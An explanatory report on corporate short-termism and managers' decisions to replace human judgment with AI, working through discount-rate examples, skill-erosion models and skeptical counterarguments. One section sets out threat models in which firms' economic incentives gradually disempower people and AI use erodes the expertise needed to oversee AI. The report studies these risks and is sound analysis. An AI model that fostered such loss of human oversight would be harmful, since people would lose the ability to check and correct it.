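# Corporate short-termism and firms' decisions to replace human judgment with AI

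## What short-termism is and what firms give up when AI replaces human judgment

Replacement of judgment means giving AI a task in which a person used to assess, decide or check, and removing that person. An insurer can now replace the people who assess claims this way, a software company the engineers who review code before customers use it, and a car maker the inspectors who look over parts. The term does not cover a claims assessor who works faster with an AI assistant but still decides each claim herself, because the firm keeps her and what she knows. It also does not cover every job cut that a company attributes to AI. Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger were among the firms that announced AI-related job cuts in 2026, and some such cuts only free up money to spend on the technology, as Bussewitz reported in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts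 wants…* (2026).

When a firm replaces employees with AI, it saves their wages almost at once, but whatever it loses with them may take years to appear. This delay connects the decision to an older dispute in economics over whether companies are short-termist. Short-termism, or managerial myopia, means choosing what raises results soon over what is worth more to the owners in the long run. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, described its classic form, in which managers who care about the current share price give up good investments to lift current earnings.

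Defining short-termism by the owners' valuation narrows the idea considerably. If the owners want cash now and accept lower profits later, a manager who gives them that is not being short-termist. Harm to dismissed workers or to customers does not count either, unless it also hurts the firm. Even a very patient firm can cause such harm, which economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision.

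### Weighing an early saving against a late cost

To compare sums that arrive in different years, a firm marks down the later ones at a yearly rate called the discount rate. At 8%, a dollar due in ten years counts as about 46 cents today; at 20%, about 16 cents. A decision's net present value is the total of its gains minus its losses, each marked down to today. If it is positive, the decision leaves the owners better off at that rate.

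A hypothetical insurer replaces its claims assessors with AI and saves $4 million a year for ten years. From the fourth year on, it also bears costs of $7 million a year from wrong payouts, disputes and outside experts, because nobody left on staff can tell a bad decision from a good one. The firm gains $4 million a year in years 1 to 3 and loses a net $3 million a year in years 4 to 10. Discounted at 8% a year, with each sum counted at the end of its year, the early gains are worth $10.3 million and the later losses $12.4 million. The net present value is about minus $2.1 million, so owners who discount at 8% should reject the replacement.

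A manager could still approve the plan, for any of the reasons in the lower rows of this table.

| Who evaluates the plan | Discount rate | Years counted | Yearly cost expected from year 4 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owners | 8% | 10 | $7m | −$2.1m |
| A manager with a high discount rate | 20% | 10 | $7m | +$2.2m |
| A manager who leaves after year 3 | 8% | 3 | Not counted | +$10.3m |
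| A manager who underestimates the cost | 8% | 10 | $5m | +$6.2m |

The three managers differ, though people tend to call all of them short-sighted. A high discount rate is not a fault in itself. In the example, replacing human judgment becomes worthwhile at a rate a little over 12%, and the owners of a risky business may well demand more than that, in which case the replacement serves them. A high rate becomes short-termism when it exceeds the rate the owners would use, as when a manager applies 20% to money whose owners would apply 8%. In Stein's model, myopic managers likewise set their hurdle rate, the lowest return at which they will accept a project, above the rate that shareholders use.

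The manager who leaves after three years may discount the future at the same rate as the owners, but her effective horizon, meaning how far ahead her own rewards reach, is shorter. She can know all about year 4 and still approve the plan. Her choice looks much like that of someone with a high discount rate, and some economists treat a short horizon and a high discount rate as one thing. Caosun and Aral (2026) use a single "effective discount rate" for whoever controls the use of AI in *The Augmentation Trap*, a mathematical model of AI use and worker skill. They note that it will be lower for a worker with a long career ahead than for a manager judged on quarterly output. Combining the two is convenient in a model, but it hides a difference that matters in a real firm. Bonuses that pay out years later could lengthen the departing manager's horizon without changing how anyone values future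 money.

The last manager in the table is patient and intends to stay, but she has underestimated the later cost. A small error is enough, since any estimate below about $6.5 million a year would lead her to approve instead of refuse. Writers on short-termism have not always distinguished such errors from short-termism itself. The economist Michael Jensen, whom Stein quotes and disputes, counted managers' misunderstanding of what drives share prices among the causes of myopic behavior. The distinction matters because better information about AI would correct the mistaken manager's decision but not the departing manager's.

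### Why managers watch the next quarter

A manager's horizon can be shorter than the owners' partly because of how public companies report. Companies listed in the United States must publish results every quarter, including earnings per share, which is profit for the period divided by the number of shares. In May 2026 the markets regulator, the SEC (2026), proposed letting them report twice a year instead. It was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticized it for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

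Before each earnings report, analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts of earnings per share, and the average of those forecasts usually serves as the firm's earnings target. Investors use the reported figure to judge later years too, so a miss tends to push the share price down. This directly affects top managers, because bonuses and shares make up much of their pay.

Executives also lose pay, and sometimes their jobs, when the firm misses analysts' forecasts. Srinivasan (2008), in *CEO and CFO Career Consequences to Missing Quarterly Earnings Benchmarks*, reported on work with Rick Mergenthaler and Shiva Rajgopal that covered about 1,500 US companies from 1993 to 2004. Chief executives whose firms missed the forecast in two quarters of a year received bonuses lower by 14% of salary, and equity grants 24% smaller, than if there had been no misses. With four misses, these penalties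 rose to 28% and 48%, and the probability of dismissal rose by about 1.5 percentage points, against an average of 3%. The estimates control for share returns, return on assets and the size of the shortfall, so boards were apparently not just punishing poor performance, although directors may have known of weaknesses that these measures don't capture. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, likewise found lower pay among managers whose firms only just missed.

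A firm records wages as an expense in the quarter it pays them. If the invented insurer has 40 million shares, saving $4 million a year adds ten cents to its yearly earnings per share before tax, which could be enough to meet a target it would otherwise narrowly miss. In surveys that Terry cites, almost half of the executives admit they would make a similar trade, rejecting a profitable project rather than missing a short-term profit target.

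Stein's argument also requires that outsiders cannot see what the manager is giving up. Investors can easily spot a canceled factory, but they have more trouble spotting cuts to an investment that looks like an ordinary running cost. Stein's example is extra staff time for clients, which builds loyalty over years but reduces current profit. An experienced claims assessor is a similar case. If a firm replaces her with AI, investors can see the drop in salary costs but have no measure of the knowledge the firm has lost.

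### What the firm loses later

Institutional knowledge is what a firm's staff together know about its systems, clients and past decisions. Much of it is tacit, learned through practice and never written down. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, lists the kinds that no AI vendor can supply from outside: knowledge of the clients, the old computer systems, the regulator's habits and "the reasons a decision was taken in 2019". Lynn Gribble, a management scholar at UNSW Business School, gives an example in UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI job cuts risk weakening business judgement*. Lending staff may habitually check every loan they are about to refuse for three further things, which might change the number of borrowers by 5%. If nobody passed on the reason for the check, an AI system that works from the written procedure will leave it out. Gribble allows that some inherited habits are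 bad, so a firm may benefit from losing some of them. But it cannot tell which ones. Ford discovered some of what it needed only when its AI quality-control tools fell short and it hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers.

A firm also needs oversight capacity, which is the ability to notice, understand and correct mistakes in work done by AI. This ability depends largely on people's experience of doing the work themselves. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* says that experts with this experience know "where a confident-sounding model is likely to be wrong", and warns that fewer people are now getting the training needed to become such experts.

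Amazon's website failures in March 2026 show how an error can get past a human reviewer. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that several outages struck the retail site within a week, one of which kept customers from checkout and their accounts for six hours. Internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to changes that engineers had made with AI help. Amazon disputes this, telling Fortune (2026) that only one incident involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI, according to the company's account in Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers*, an engineer followed incorrect guidance that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki page. The case shows that human review protects a firm only if the reviewer can recognize bad advice. It is not evidence against job cuts themselves, because nothing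 in the account suggests that Amazon had dismissed someone who would have known better.

Replacing people with AI can also be hard to reverse. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, relied on an AI chatbot for much of its customer service and in 2025 began recruiting people for the work again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had gone too far and that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", according to UNSW BusinessThink. Klarna could find customer service workers on the open market, but a firm that needs the one person who understood its billing system is in a weaker position. Many laid-off workers do not want to return, and those who would consider it are asking for more money, Lucy Beaumont of the testing company SHL told Bussewitz.

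The longer a firm relies on AI, the harder it may be to return to human judgment. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population of workers who copy their more successful peers and whose own skill fades while they rely on AI. In the model, lost skill makes it harder to leave AI, not to adopt it, and leaving gets harder the longer workers have used it. A temporary benefit, such as a period of low AI prices, can leave everyone dependent on AI after the benefit has gone. The model's agents are simplified, and how quickly real skills fade has to be measured separately. Still, the results give firms a reason to consider the option value of waiting, which is the value of postponing a step that is hard to undo until they know more. For example, a firm that keeps half its assessors for two years pays their wages to keep that option.

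### Why an obedient AI does not solve the problem

Much work on AI safety aims to build systems that do what their principal, the person they act for, wants. Suppose that this work succeeds completely. The manager with three years left asks a perfectly obedient AI how to raise profit over those three years. It recommends replacing the assessors, which is the correct answer to her question, and then does their job as well as it can. The AI has worked as intended, and by following her instructions it has also adopted her short horizon. An honest warning about year 4 would help a manager who had underestimated the cost, but this one already knows about it and will have left by then. An AI that overruled her would create a different problem by substituting its own valuation for hers. Obedience alone therefore does not protect a firm from bad delegation, or a society in which many firms delegate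 at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence as companies follow their economic incentives to replace them, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies handing decisions to AI because holding back "courts immediate economic disadvantage", until the dependence becomes very expensive to undo. Both works describe a possible future. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) raises a milder concern about individual users, warning that systems optimized for immediate helpfulness may weaken the long-term abilities of the people they help.

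### The competing explanations

Those who blame short horizons expect managers to replace more human judgment than owners would want, because the savings come while the manager is still in the job and many of the losses come later. Others hold that firms weigh the future well enough and replace people where doing so is profitable. They can cite evidence in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* that investors penalize short-sighted cuts to research, and Terry's estimate that short-term pressure raises a firm's value by about 1% because it disciplines managers. A third group blames competition. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that rivalry drives firms to automate more than is good for workers or owners, no matter how far ahead each firm looks. A fourth explanation is that executives overrate what AI can do or overlook what their staff did, and would make the same mistake even if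 they expected to stay in the job for another twenty years.

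## The case that short-horizon managers will replace too much

In the insurer example, the manager who leaves after year 3 approves a plan that costs the owners $2.1 million. In Stein's 1989 model, managers sacrifice future earnings even though investors are never fooled. Stein built the model to answer economists' standard objection that if investors see through such a plan, the share price falls and a manager who holds shares loses money too, so she has no reason to go ahead.

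### Why managers inflate earnings that fool nobody

In the model, a firm's earnings have a lasting part, which changes gradually, and a temporary part, which is noise. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors treat a good year as partial evidence that later years will be good. Managers can raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, which they do by skipping a worthwhile investment or selling an asset too early and giving up its return. The first dollar borrowed costs the firm only its ordinary return, but each further dollar costs more because managers sacrifice the weakest projects first. Investors cannot see how much a particular firm has borrowed.

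To illustrate the temptation with invented numbers, suppose that the owners discount at 8%, that the manager sells 5% of her shares each year, and that an extra dollar of earnings leads investors to expect 20 cents more in every later year. At 8%, 20 cents a year forever is worth $2.50, so the extra dollar raises the value of the firm's shares by that amount, and the manager can cash in 5% of the gain on her own shares. Stein's formula then has her borrow until the last dollar costs the firm $1.28 next year, while the owners would want her to stop at $1.08. In effect, she rejects every hidden investment that returns less than 28%.

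Investors know that managers behave like this, so they estimate how much managers usually borrow from future earnings, subtract the effect from reported earnings and arrive at the right share price. But they make the same subtraction for a manager who has borrowed nothing, and so undervalue her firm. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each act sensibly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Everyone would gain if managers stopped inflating earnings and investors stopped suspecting them, but once investors trusted the figures, each manager would have a reason to inflate them again.

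This reasoning also weakens two pieces of evidence that Jensen offered against corporate myopia. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, which Jensen took to mean that managers have no reason to hold back. In the example, though, the manager announces only projects that return at least 28%, and investors would welcome those. Jensen also pointed to young biotechnology firms that lose money and still command high share prices. Current earnings are a poor guide to such a firm's future, so its managers gain little by inflating them. Investors give more weight to current earnings at an established company with steady profits. If the model applies to AI, over-replacement should be more common at a mature bank or insurer than at a start-up.

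The argument also does not depend on impatient shareholders. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that a trader who plans to sell next month can still profit from a factory that will pay off in ten years, because the share price rises once investors learn of it. But this requires investors to recognize the investment, and the model concerns investments they cannot see. Investors' priorities may also matter. Aghion and Stein (2008) study firms that must divide their effort between growth and profit margins while the stock market shifts its emphasis between the two. Wage savings improve margins directly, so a market that rewards margins would add to the temptation to cut staff.

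The 1989 model fits AI imperfectly in one respect, because its managers repay what they borrow within a single period, whereas a workforce may lose its judgment over many years. The model explains why a manager would want to run down a hidden asset, but not how fast the asset shrinks or how much of it she would use up.

### A model of AI use and fading skill

Caosun and Aral address both questions. In their model, someone decides what share of a worker's job, u, to do with AI. The worker has skill S, and her output is

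output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is the work she does unaided. The second is the work done with AI, which depends on three properties of the tool: what AI contributes no matter who uses it (α), how much the result depends on the user's skill (β), and how quickly the benefit shrinks as AI spreads to parts of the job that suit it less (γ).

Skill changes over time by a second rule:

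yearly change in skill = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

S̄ is the skill she would reach if she always worked unaided, and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. Her skill drifts towards three quarters of S̄ if she gives AI a quarter of her work, and towards zero if she gives it everything.

The decision-maker chooses u to maximize total output, discounted at a rate δ. Caosun and Aral set δ at 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay three years and at 0.10 for a worker with ten years ahead of her. A manager who leaves at a rate of one third a year stays three years on average, and the chance that she will be gone reduces the weight of later years just as a 33% discount rate would.

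The manager and the worker both foresee the loss of skill perfectly, but the manager still chooses more AI at every level of skill, as long as neither prefers to use it for none or all of the work. In the paper's illustration (α = 0.8, β = 1.3, κ = 0.3, S̄ = 1), AI use settles at 0.26 and skill at 0.75 if the manager decides, compared with 0.14 and 0.86 if the worker does. Catrinescu reproduced these figures from the April 2026 version of the paper, which has since changed. The output formula implies that output ends up about 6% below its pre-AI level under the manager's choice and about 1% below under the worker's.

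Depending on α and β, a use of AI falls into one of five regions.

| What the decision-maker does | Long-run result | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does not use AI | Unchanged | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| Uses AI for part of the job | Worse than without AI | Entry-level financial analysis drafted by a language model |
| Hands over the whole job | Worse than without AI | Customer service scripting |
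| Uses AI for part of the job | Better than without AI | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| Hands over the whole job | Better than without AI | Data entry, templated letters |

The examples are illustrative, and the same job can move to another region if the firm changes how people work with the tool. A shorter horizon enlarges the regions where the long-run result is worse. Output rises at first wherever the firm adopts AI, so a manager who watches only output cannot tell a harmful use from a good one.

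The horizon also affects which kind of tool a firm prefers. A law firm can have its associates draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version, which is slower but makes the final product depend on their judgment. Caosun and Aral expect a manager judged on quarterly output to choose the faster arrangement, which has a high α and a low β. They also argue that when β is below 1, workers can split into two groups, where experienced staff reach their full skill and beginners lose all of theirs, and that a manager's shorter horizon can move a worker from one group to the other. Their plotted example shows the split but not the effect of the horizon, because its dividing line assumes a decision-maker who gives future skill no weight.

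### A case that can be worked by hand

When β = 1 and full skill is also 1, the best level of use has a short formula:

u = (α − κ/(δ + κ)) / 2γ

The fraction κ/(δ + κ) is the weight the decision-maker gives to lost skill. Skill fades gradually, so someone who discounts heavily hardly counts the later part of the loss. With κ = 0.3, the weight is 0.48 for the three-year manager, 0.75 for an owner who discounts at 10% and 0.86 for an owner who discounts at 5%. An AI with α = 0.8 is therefore well worth using for the manager, barely worth using for the first owner and not worth using for the second.

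With γ = 1, the manager gives AI 16% of the work. Output jumps by about 10%, then declines as skill fades. It drops below its original level after about 3.4 years, shortly after the average manager has left, and settles about 6% below that level. By her own reckoning, the manager has raised the value of the work by 2.6%. An owner who discounts at 10% has lost about 1.8% of that value, and one who discounts at 5% has lost about 3.5%. Owners gain only if their discount rate is above 17%.

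These losses are modest because γ = 1 makes AI's usefulness decline quickly, so neither side would hand over the whole job. Caosun and Aral draw their map of the five regions using γ = 0.15, which describes a tool that suits almost all of the job. If only γ changes to that value, the manager hands over the whole job.

| | AI suits part of the job (γ = 1) | AI suits nearly all of it (γ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
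| Share of work the manager gives to AI | 16% | 100% |
| Share an owner discounting at 10% would give | 2.5% | 17% |
| Output just after adoption | +10% | +65% |
| Years until output is below its old level | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Output in the long run | −6% | −35% |
| Value lost by an owner discounting at 10% | 1.8% | 10% |
| Value lost by an owner discounting at 5% | 3.5% | 21% |

The right-hand column is the model's strongest support for the claim that short horizons lead to too much replacement. The owner would use AI as an assistant, while the manager, who has the same tool and the same knowledge of its effects, would give it the entire job. An owner who discounts at 10% would hand over the entire job and accept lower long-run output only if α were between 1.05 and 1.15. The manager would do so if α were anywhere between 0.78 and 1.15, a range nearly four times as wide.

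### How good output can hide lost capability

Owners who noticed their firm losing skill could step in before output fell. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) suggests why they might not notice, distinguishing masking from erosion. Masking happens when AI produces plausible work and people conclude that it has replaced the ability behind the work. Erosion is the slower weakening of the people and training that ability depends on.

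The process starts with masking, in which AI output looks like a substitute for human work and managers infer that the firm no longer needs the underlying skill. They hire less, run smaller teams and rely more on outside AI suppliers. The remaining staff spend more time checking AI output, unwritten knowledge leaves with the people who had it, and fewer juniors get the practice they need to become experts. When many firms do this at once, whole professions lose their entry routes. Rohde calls the accumulated shortfall "capability debt", by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up by taking shortcuts that someone must fix later.

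The losses are also hard to attribute. If a company freezes hiring and lacks experienced maintenance engineers five years later, nobody can trace the shortage to one decision, so the borrowing Stein describes stays hidden.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* is a conceptual paper that combines findings from software engineering, labor economics and political economy into one proposed mechanism. Rohde acknowledges that it does not measure how much labor AI has replaced. Its most concrete evidence is a 2025 randomized trial by the research organization METR, in which experienced open-source developers worked on large software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to present performance. The developers' mistaken impression is more relevant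 because it shows that even experts can misjudge how AI affects their work. The paper also cites contrary evidence from the software research program DORA, which found that many teams produce more with AI, especially where engineering practices were already strong. Rohde thinks such results support using AI to assist skilled staff but leave open whether a firm can do without them.

The mechanism also only partly supports the case against short horizons, because a manager fooled by masking is mistaken rather than short-termist. MIT Sloan reports that Eric So, a professor at the school, likewise suggests businesses may be overlooking what widespread AI use does to institutional knowledge. Masking would also help a manager who isn't fooled, since it keeps the board and investors from noticing what it hides. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) observes that heavy AI use may even erode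 the expertise staff need to supervise AI.

### How far the model supports the claim about firms

The "augmentation trap" in the paper's title is a use of AI that leaves a worker's lifetime welfare, discounted at her own rate, lower than it would have been without AI. Caosun and Aral mention that managers and long-term shareholders can be at odds in the same way, but for simplicity they analyze managers and workers. In the basic version of the model, the worker's welfare is just her discounted output, so substituting the owners' discount rate gives the owners' loss, as in the case worked above. This substitution is less reliable once workers can change jobs. A worker carries her lost skill through the rest of her career, while her employer bears the loss only as long as she stays and may be able to replace her with someone whose skills are intact. Workers in the model can also value their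 skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as better prospects elsewhere. Ignoring that value imposes an externality on workers but does not make the firm short-termist.

A decline in skill does not prove a short horizon either. The ten-year worker in the illustration also lets her skill fall, to 0.86, by choice. In the hand-worked case with γ = 1, even the owner who discounts at 10% accepts long-run output about 0.6% lower, because the early gains are worth slightly more to her than the later losses. Someone who decides for herself can never fall into the trap, since she could always have refused AI. A study that finds staff losing skill after their firm adopts AI would therefore still have to show that the firm's owners would have chosen differently. In Catrinescu's larger model, where AI takes over more of the firm's tasks as it improves, lengthening the horizon from three years to ten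 reduces the work lost by 2050 from 9.1% to 5.7%, which gives an idea of how much the horizon contributes.

The most important assumption is probably that AI never improves. Caosun and Aral keep α and β fixed, though they recognize that α tends to rise as AI gets better. If α doubles to 1.6 in the hand-worked case, with γ = 1, the manager gives AI 56% of the work and skill falls to 0.44. Output still settles about 2% above its old level, and an owner who discounts at 10% gains 16%. She would have gained 18% if she had set the level of use herself. The difference, about 1.9% of the work's value before AI, is the same as it was when α was 0.8. Better AI can thus turn the owner's loss into a gain while the manager still overuses it just as much. For a tool that suits nearly the whole job, the overuse also disappears once α passes 1.05, because the owner wants to hand over everything too. But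 β can change as well. People tend to check AI output less carefully as they get used to it, and Caosun and Aral warn that this alone could make a good use of AI harmful.

The model also leaves out wages and dismissals. Even when AI does the whole job, a skilled worker remains to direct it, and her knowledge keeps improving the result until that knowledge fades. Including the wage saved by dismissing her would make replacement more attractive to the manager, but also to a patient owner. However, the model understates how hard it would be to reverse a mistaken replacement after dismissing her. In the model, a worker who stops using AI recovers half of her lost skill in about 2.3 years, but a firm that has dismissed her has no worker to rebuild that skill through practice.

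Another assumption is that using AI always erodes skill. A programmer who delegates routine code may forget parts of a language while getting better at designing whole systems, and the model includes only the first effect. Fudenberg and Levine (2026) assume, as Caosun and Aral do, that AI prevents people from learning by doing. They study a junior researcher who chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a longer one with a larger, later reward. AI can tempt the researcher into the short project, and if resisting takes effort, having AI available can do harm even when the researcher doesn't use it. But in their model AI may also lead the researcher to acquire more skill, so losing practice on some tasks need not mean less skill overall.

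How quickly people lose skill and how heavily managers discount the future are empirical questions. The 33% rate is an assumption about a manager with three years left, not an estimate of how managers behave. Caosun and Aral compared their model with nine existing experiments on AI and productivity and found support for their distinction between α and β, but the experiments did not follow workers long enough to test the model's predictions about skill. Caosun and Aral propose a direct test in which a firm would randomly assign some managers to short-term bonuses and others to targets spanning several years. They predict heavier AI use and greater skill loss under the short-term bonuses, but no difference where AI is clearly beneficial. The prediction of no difference appears to conflict with their result that a shorter horizon increases AI use whenever people and AI share the work.

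## The case that firms weigh the future well enough

The manager in Caosun and Aral's model overuses AI because she is assumed to have a three-year horizon. Skeptics doubt that real companies behave as if their horizons were that short. Critics have accused American firms of short-termism since around 1980, and skeptics argue that if the critics were right, four decades of neglected investment would have done visible damage by now.

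### Looking for the damage

The economist Steven Kaplan made the simplest version of this argument in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018). A firm that turns down worthwhile investments earns more for a few years and less afterwards. If large US firms had been doing this since the 1980s, their profits would have fallen long ago, but corporate profits were near record levels when Kaplan wrote.

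In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2020), the legal scholar Mark Roe extends the test to investment. If impatient shareholders were making companies underinvest, capital spending should have fallen further in the United States than in countries where stock markets matter less, but it fell across the developed world, including Germany and Japan. If share buybacks were draining companies of cash, their cash holdings should have fallen. From 2007 to 2016, public companies paid shareholders about $3.3 trillion more than they raised by issuing shares, but their long-term borrowing grew by $3.75 trillion and their cash holdings rose. Spending on research and development, which critics expected to shrink, has grown as a share of the economy since the 1970s.

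Investors also pay high prices for profits that are years away. In 2018 the five most valuable US companies, all in technology, together sold for 35 times their yearly earnings. A buyer at that price would earn less than 3% a year if profits never grew. Roe notes in *How Big Is the Problem of Stock-Market-Driven Short-Termism?* that seven of the ten leading biotechnology firms that went public in 2019 had no approved drug. The pandemic cut expected earnings for the second quarter of 2020 by more than 40%, but share prices fell only modestly, then recovered and ended the year at a record. If investors can wait a decade for a drug, they can presumably wait for the benefits of an experienced claims department, so a manager who explains why she is keeping hers should have little to fear from them.

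Kaplan's argument has a gap, because profits reflect only the costs a firm bears itself. An insurer whose AI refuses valid claims may stay profitable for decades if few customers appeal. Roe similarly argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022) that a company can leak toxins into the groundwater year after year as a long-term strategy, and that a longer horizon would not stop it. A firm can therefore earn high profits while customers, dismissed workers or other firms suffer large losses. But such externalities are not short-termism, and critics who accuse managers of shortchanging the owners need evidence that profits would otherwise have been even higher.

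National totals are too coarse to settle whether short-termism does harm. An early version of Terry's paper, which Roe cites, put the loss at about 0.1% of yearly growth, which is too small to see in a chart of profits or research spending. Weak competition may also have kept profits high while firms invested too little. Roe considers weak competition a more likely cause of low capital spending than short-termism, but it would also hide the damage Kaplan was looking for.

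Companies also report what they spend on research, but not what their claims assessors know. Roe considers this kind of reporting gap the most plausible cause of short-termism in principle, but infers from the healthy totals that its effect on the whole economy is modest. That inference is weaker for institutional knowledge, which none of the totals include.

The technology giants may also be poor examples. Zoffer (2019) argues in *Short-Termism and Antitrust's Innovation Paradox* that they escape short-term pressure because they dominate concentrated markets. A company with profits to spare can fund long-term projects and still meet its earnings target, whereas a mid-sized insurer may have to choose between the two. The founders of Google and Facebook also hold extra votes that protect them from shareholder pressure, although Roe replies that investors value both companies so highly that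 the founders hardly need this protection.

Roe's broader answer is that the economy does not need any particular firm to be patient. When a large company neglects a good project, venture capital funds, private owners or rivals have reason to take it up. This works well for drug research, which a start-up can do at least as well as an established firm. But no start-up can rebuild an insurer's knowledge of its own old policies. A rival that kept its assessors might win the insurer's customers, and the economy would then lose little, but the insurer's owners would still have lost money. Roe accepts that some public companies are short-termist and disputes only that they seriously harm the economy as a whole. That conclusion is of limited help in determining whether particular firms hand too much judgment to AI.

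### Earnings pressure as a check on waste

Some skeptics go further and regard earnings pressure as useful. Without it, managers may spend shareholders' money on acquisitions that enlarge their empire, on pet projects, or on staff who have too little to do. Roe recalls that public companies in the 1970s and 1980s hoarded cash and often used it to buy businesses that did not fit, creating groups that were too large and later had to break up. Patient owners can also want low investment. Roe cites a 2018 study by Jarrad Harford, Ambrus Kecskés and Sattar Mansi, in which long-term shareholders led firms to invest less and pay out more, with less waste and better results from research.

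Changing too slowly can also harm a firm. When the Wausau Paper Company closed a mill in Wisconsin, two US senators blamed short-termist hedge funds and proposed a law to restrain them. Roe thinks the company had been too slow to change. Demand for printing paper had been falling for years as offices and readers moved to screens, and Wausau kept to its old business for so long that it had to change abruptly. A bank that keeps a large department doing work AI now does better could likewise have to close it suddenly.

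When applied to AI, the discipline argument starts from the same fact that worried Stein, which is that outsiders cannot see what staff know. Suppose AI can do most of the work of a 40-person department. Its manager may want to keep her staff because she likes them or because her own standing depends on how many people she leads, so she says they hold valuable institutional knowledge. The owners cannot check that claim any better than they could check the opposite one. An earnings target at least forces her to decide which of the 40 she would argue to keep. The target also makes it harder for an executive to keep funding a favorite AI project that has produced nothing.

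Terry's finding that pressure slightly raises firms' value on average fits this account. But that average covers many kinds of spending, and a target sets only how much a manager must save, so she still chooses where to cut. If she cares mainly about the next report, she will cut whatever lowers costs soonest and draws the fewest questions. In a department with many idle people, such cuts remove mostly waste, but where a few veterans catch the expensive errors, she could cut those veterans first because they earn the most.

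### When replacing people pays

A patient firm will also replace people if AI does the job at lower total cost. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, state the condition for a single task:

C_AI + λR_AI < C_human + λR_human

C is the direct cost, which for a person is mainly pay. For AI it includes running costs and a share of the development cost, which shrinks as the firm uses the system in more places. R is risk, and λ converts it into money based on how risk-averse the organization is. The AI's risk combines unreliable output, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation, with weights that depend on the industry.

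If an assessor costs $100,000 a year and her mistakes cost another $10,000, and an AI system would do her work for $30,000, replacing her saves money as long as the AI's expected mistakes, fines and lost customers cost less than $80,000. In the model, the firm gives all of a task to whichever is cheaper, the human or the AI, unless they cost the same or a rule requires some human involvement. Under such a rule, the firm keeps as little human involvement as the rule allows.

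Banerjee and colleagues also find that if the AI's total cost never rises and the human cost stays fixed, then once it is best to give AI the whole task, it remains best. Such a firm would never need to call its assessors back. People who are optimistic about AI often make a similar argument informally, that skill kept in reserve will turn out to be worthless. Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they keep improving. An insurer that pays people to stay in practice may be guarding against errors that next year's models will not make.

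The invented insurer shows how strong this argument can be. Its plan saved $4 million a year but led to errors costing $7 million a year from year 4. Suppose better AI eventually ends those errors. The table compares replacing the assessors immediately with keeping them until then, again over ten years at an 8% discount rate.

| When better AI ends the errors | Replace now | Keep assessors until then |
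|---|---|---|
| From year 4 | +$26.8m | +$16.5m |
| From year 7 | +$12.5m | +$8.3m |
| From year 10 | +$1.2m | +$1.9m |
| Not within ten years | −$2.1m | $0 |

Owners who are sure that the improvement will arrive by year 9 should replace the assessors immediately, despite several years of losses. If they think it will come in year 7 or not at all, replacing now is better than never replacing as long as the chance of improvement is at least about one in seven. For replacing now to be better than waiting to see, the chance has to be at least about one in three. A patient owner with ordinary optimism about AI could therefore make the same choice as the manager who leaves after year 3. Caosun and Aral's far-sighted decision-makers likewise accept some loss of skill when AI is good enough.

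The strength of this argument depends partly on what kind of knowledge the firm would be keeping. Progress in AI lowers the value of general skills, such as assessing a damaged roof. It does less to replace unwritten institutional knowledge, because even a very capable system needs some record to learn it from. The firm also has to know when the AI has become good enough. A firm that still employs assessors can have them test each new model on real claims, while one without them must rely largely on the supplier's word or pay outside experts.

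Banerjee and colleagues treat the AI's risk as given, although it may depend on the people the firm dismisses. Suppose that the AI's mistakes in the example cost $40,000 a year while experienced staff catch the worst of them. The total for AI is then $70,000, against $110,000 for the assessor, so replacement looks right. If the mistakes cost $90,000 once nobody is left who can recognize them, the total rises to $120,000 and the firm is worse off. The result that AI stays the best choice also assumes that the costs of switching back are negligible, which they would not be here. The model also implies that, with risks held equal, firms should replace highly skilled workers first because they cost more. In practice, firms often pay for skill to lower the risk.

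Even a patient manager could measure the AI's errors during a trial, while her assessors were still checking its work, and fail to see that errors would rise after the assessors left. But a manager who is about to leave has less reason to look for the problem, and if the firm lets her choose λ, she decides how much weight the later risk gets.

### Why short horizons might mean too little AI

The skeptics' last argument is that anxiety about current results should make managers avoid serious AI projects, because these tend to make results worse before they make them better.

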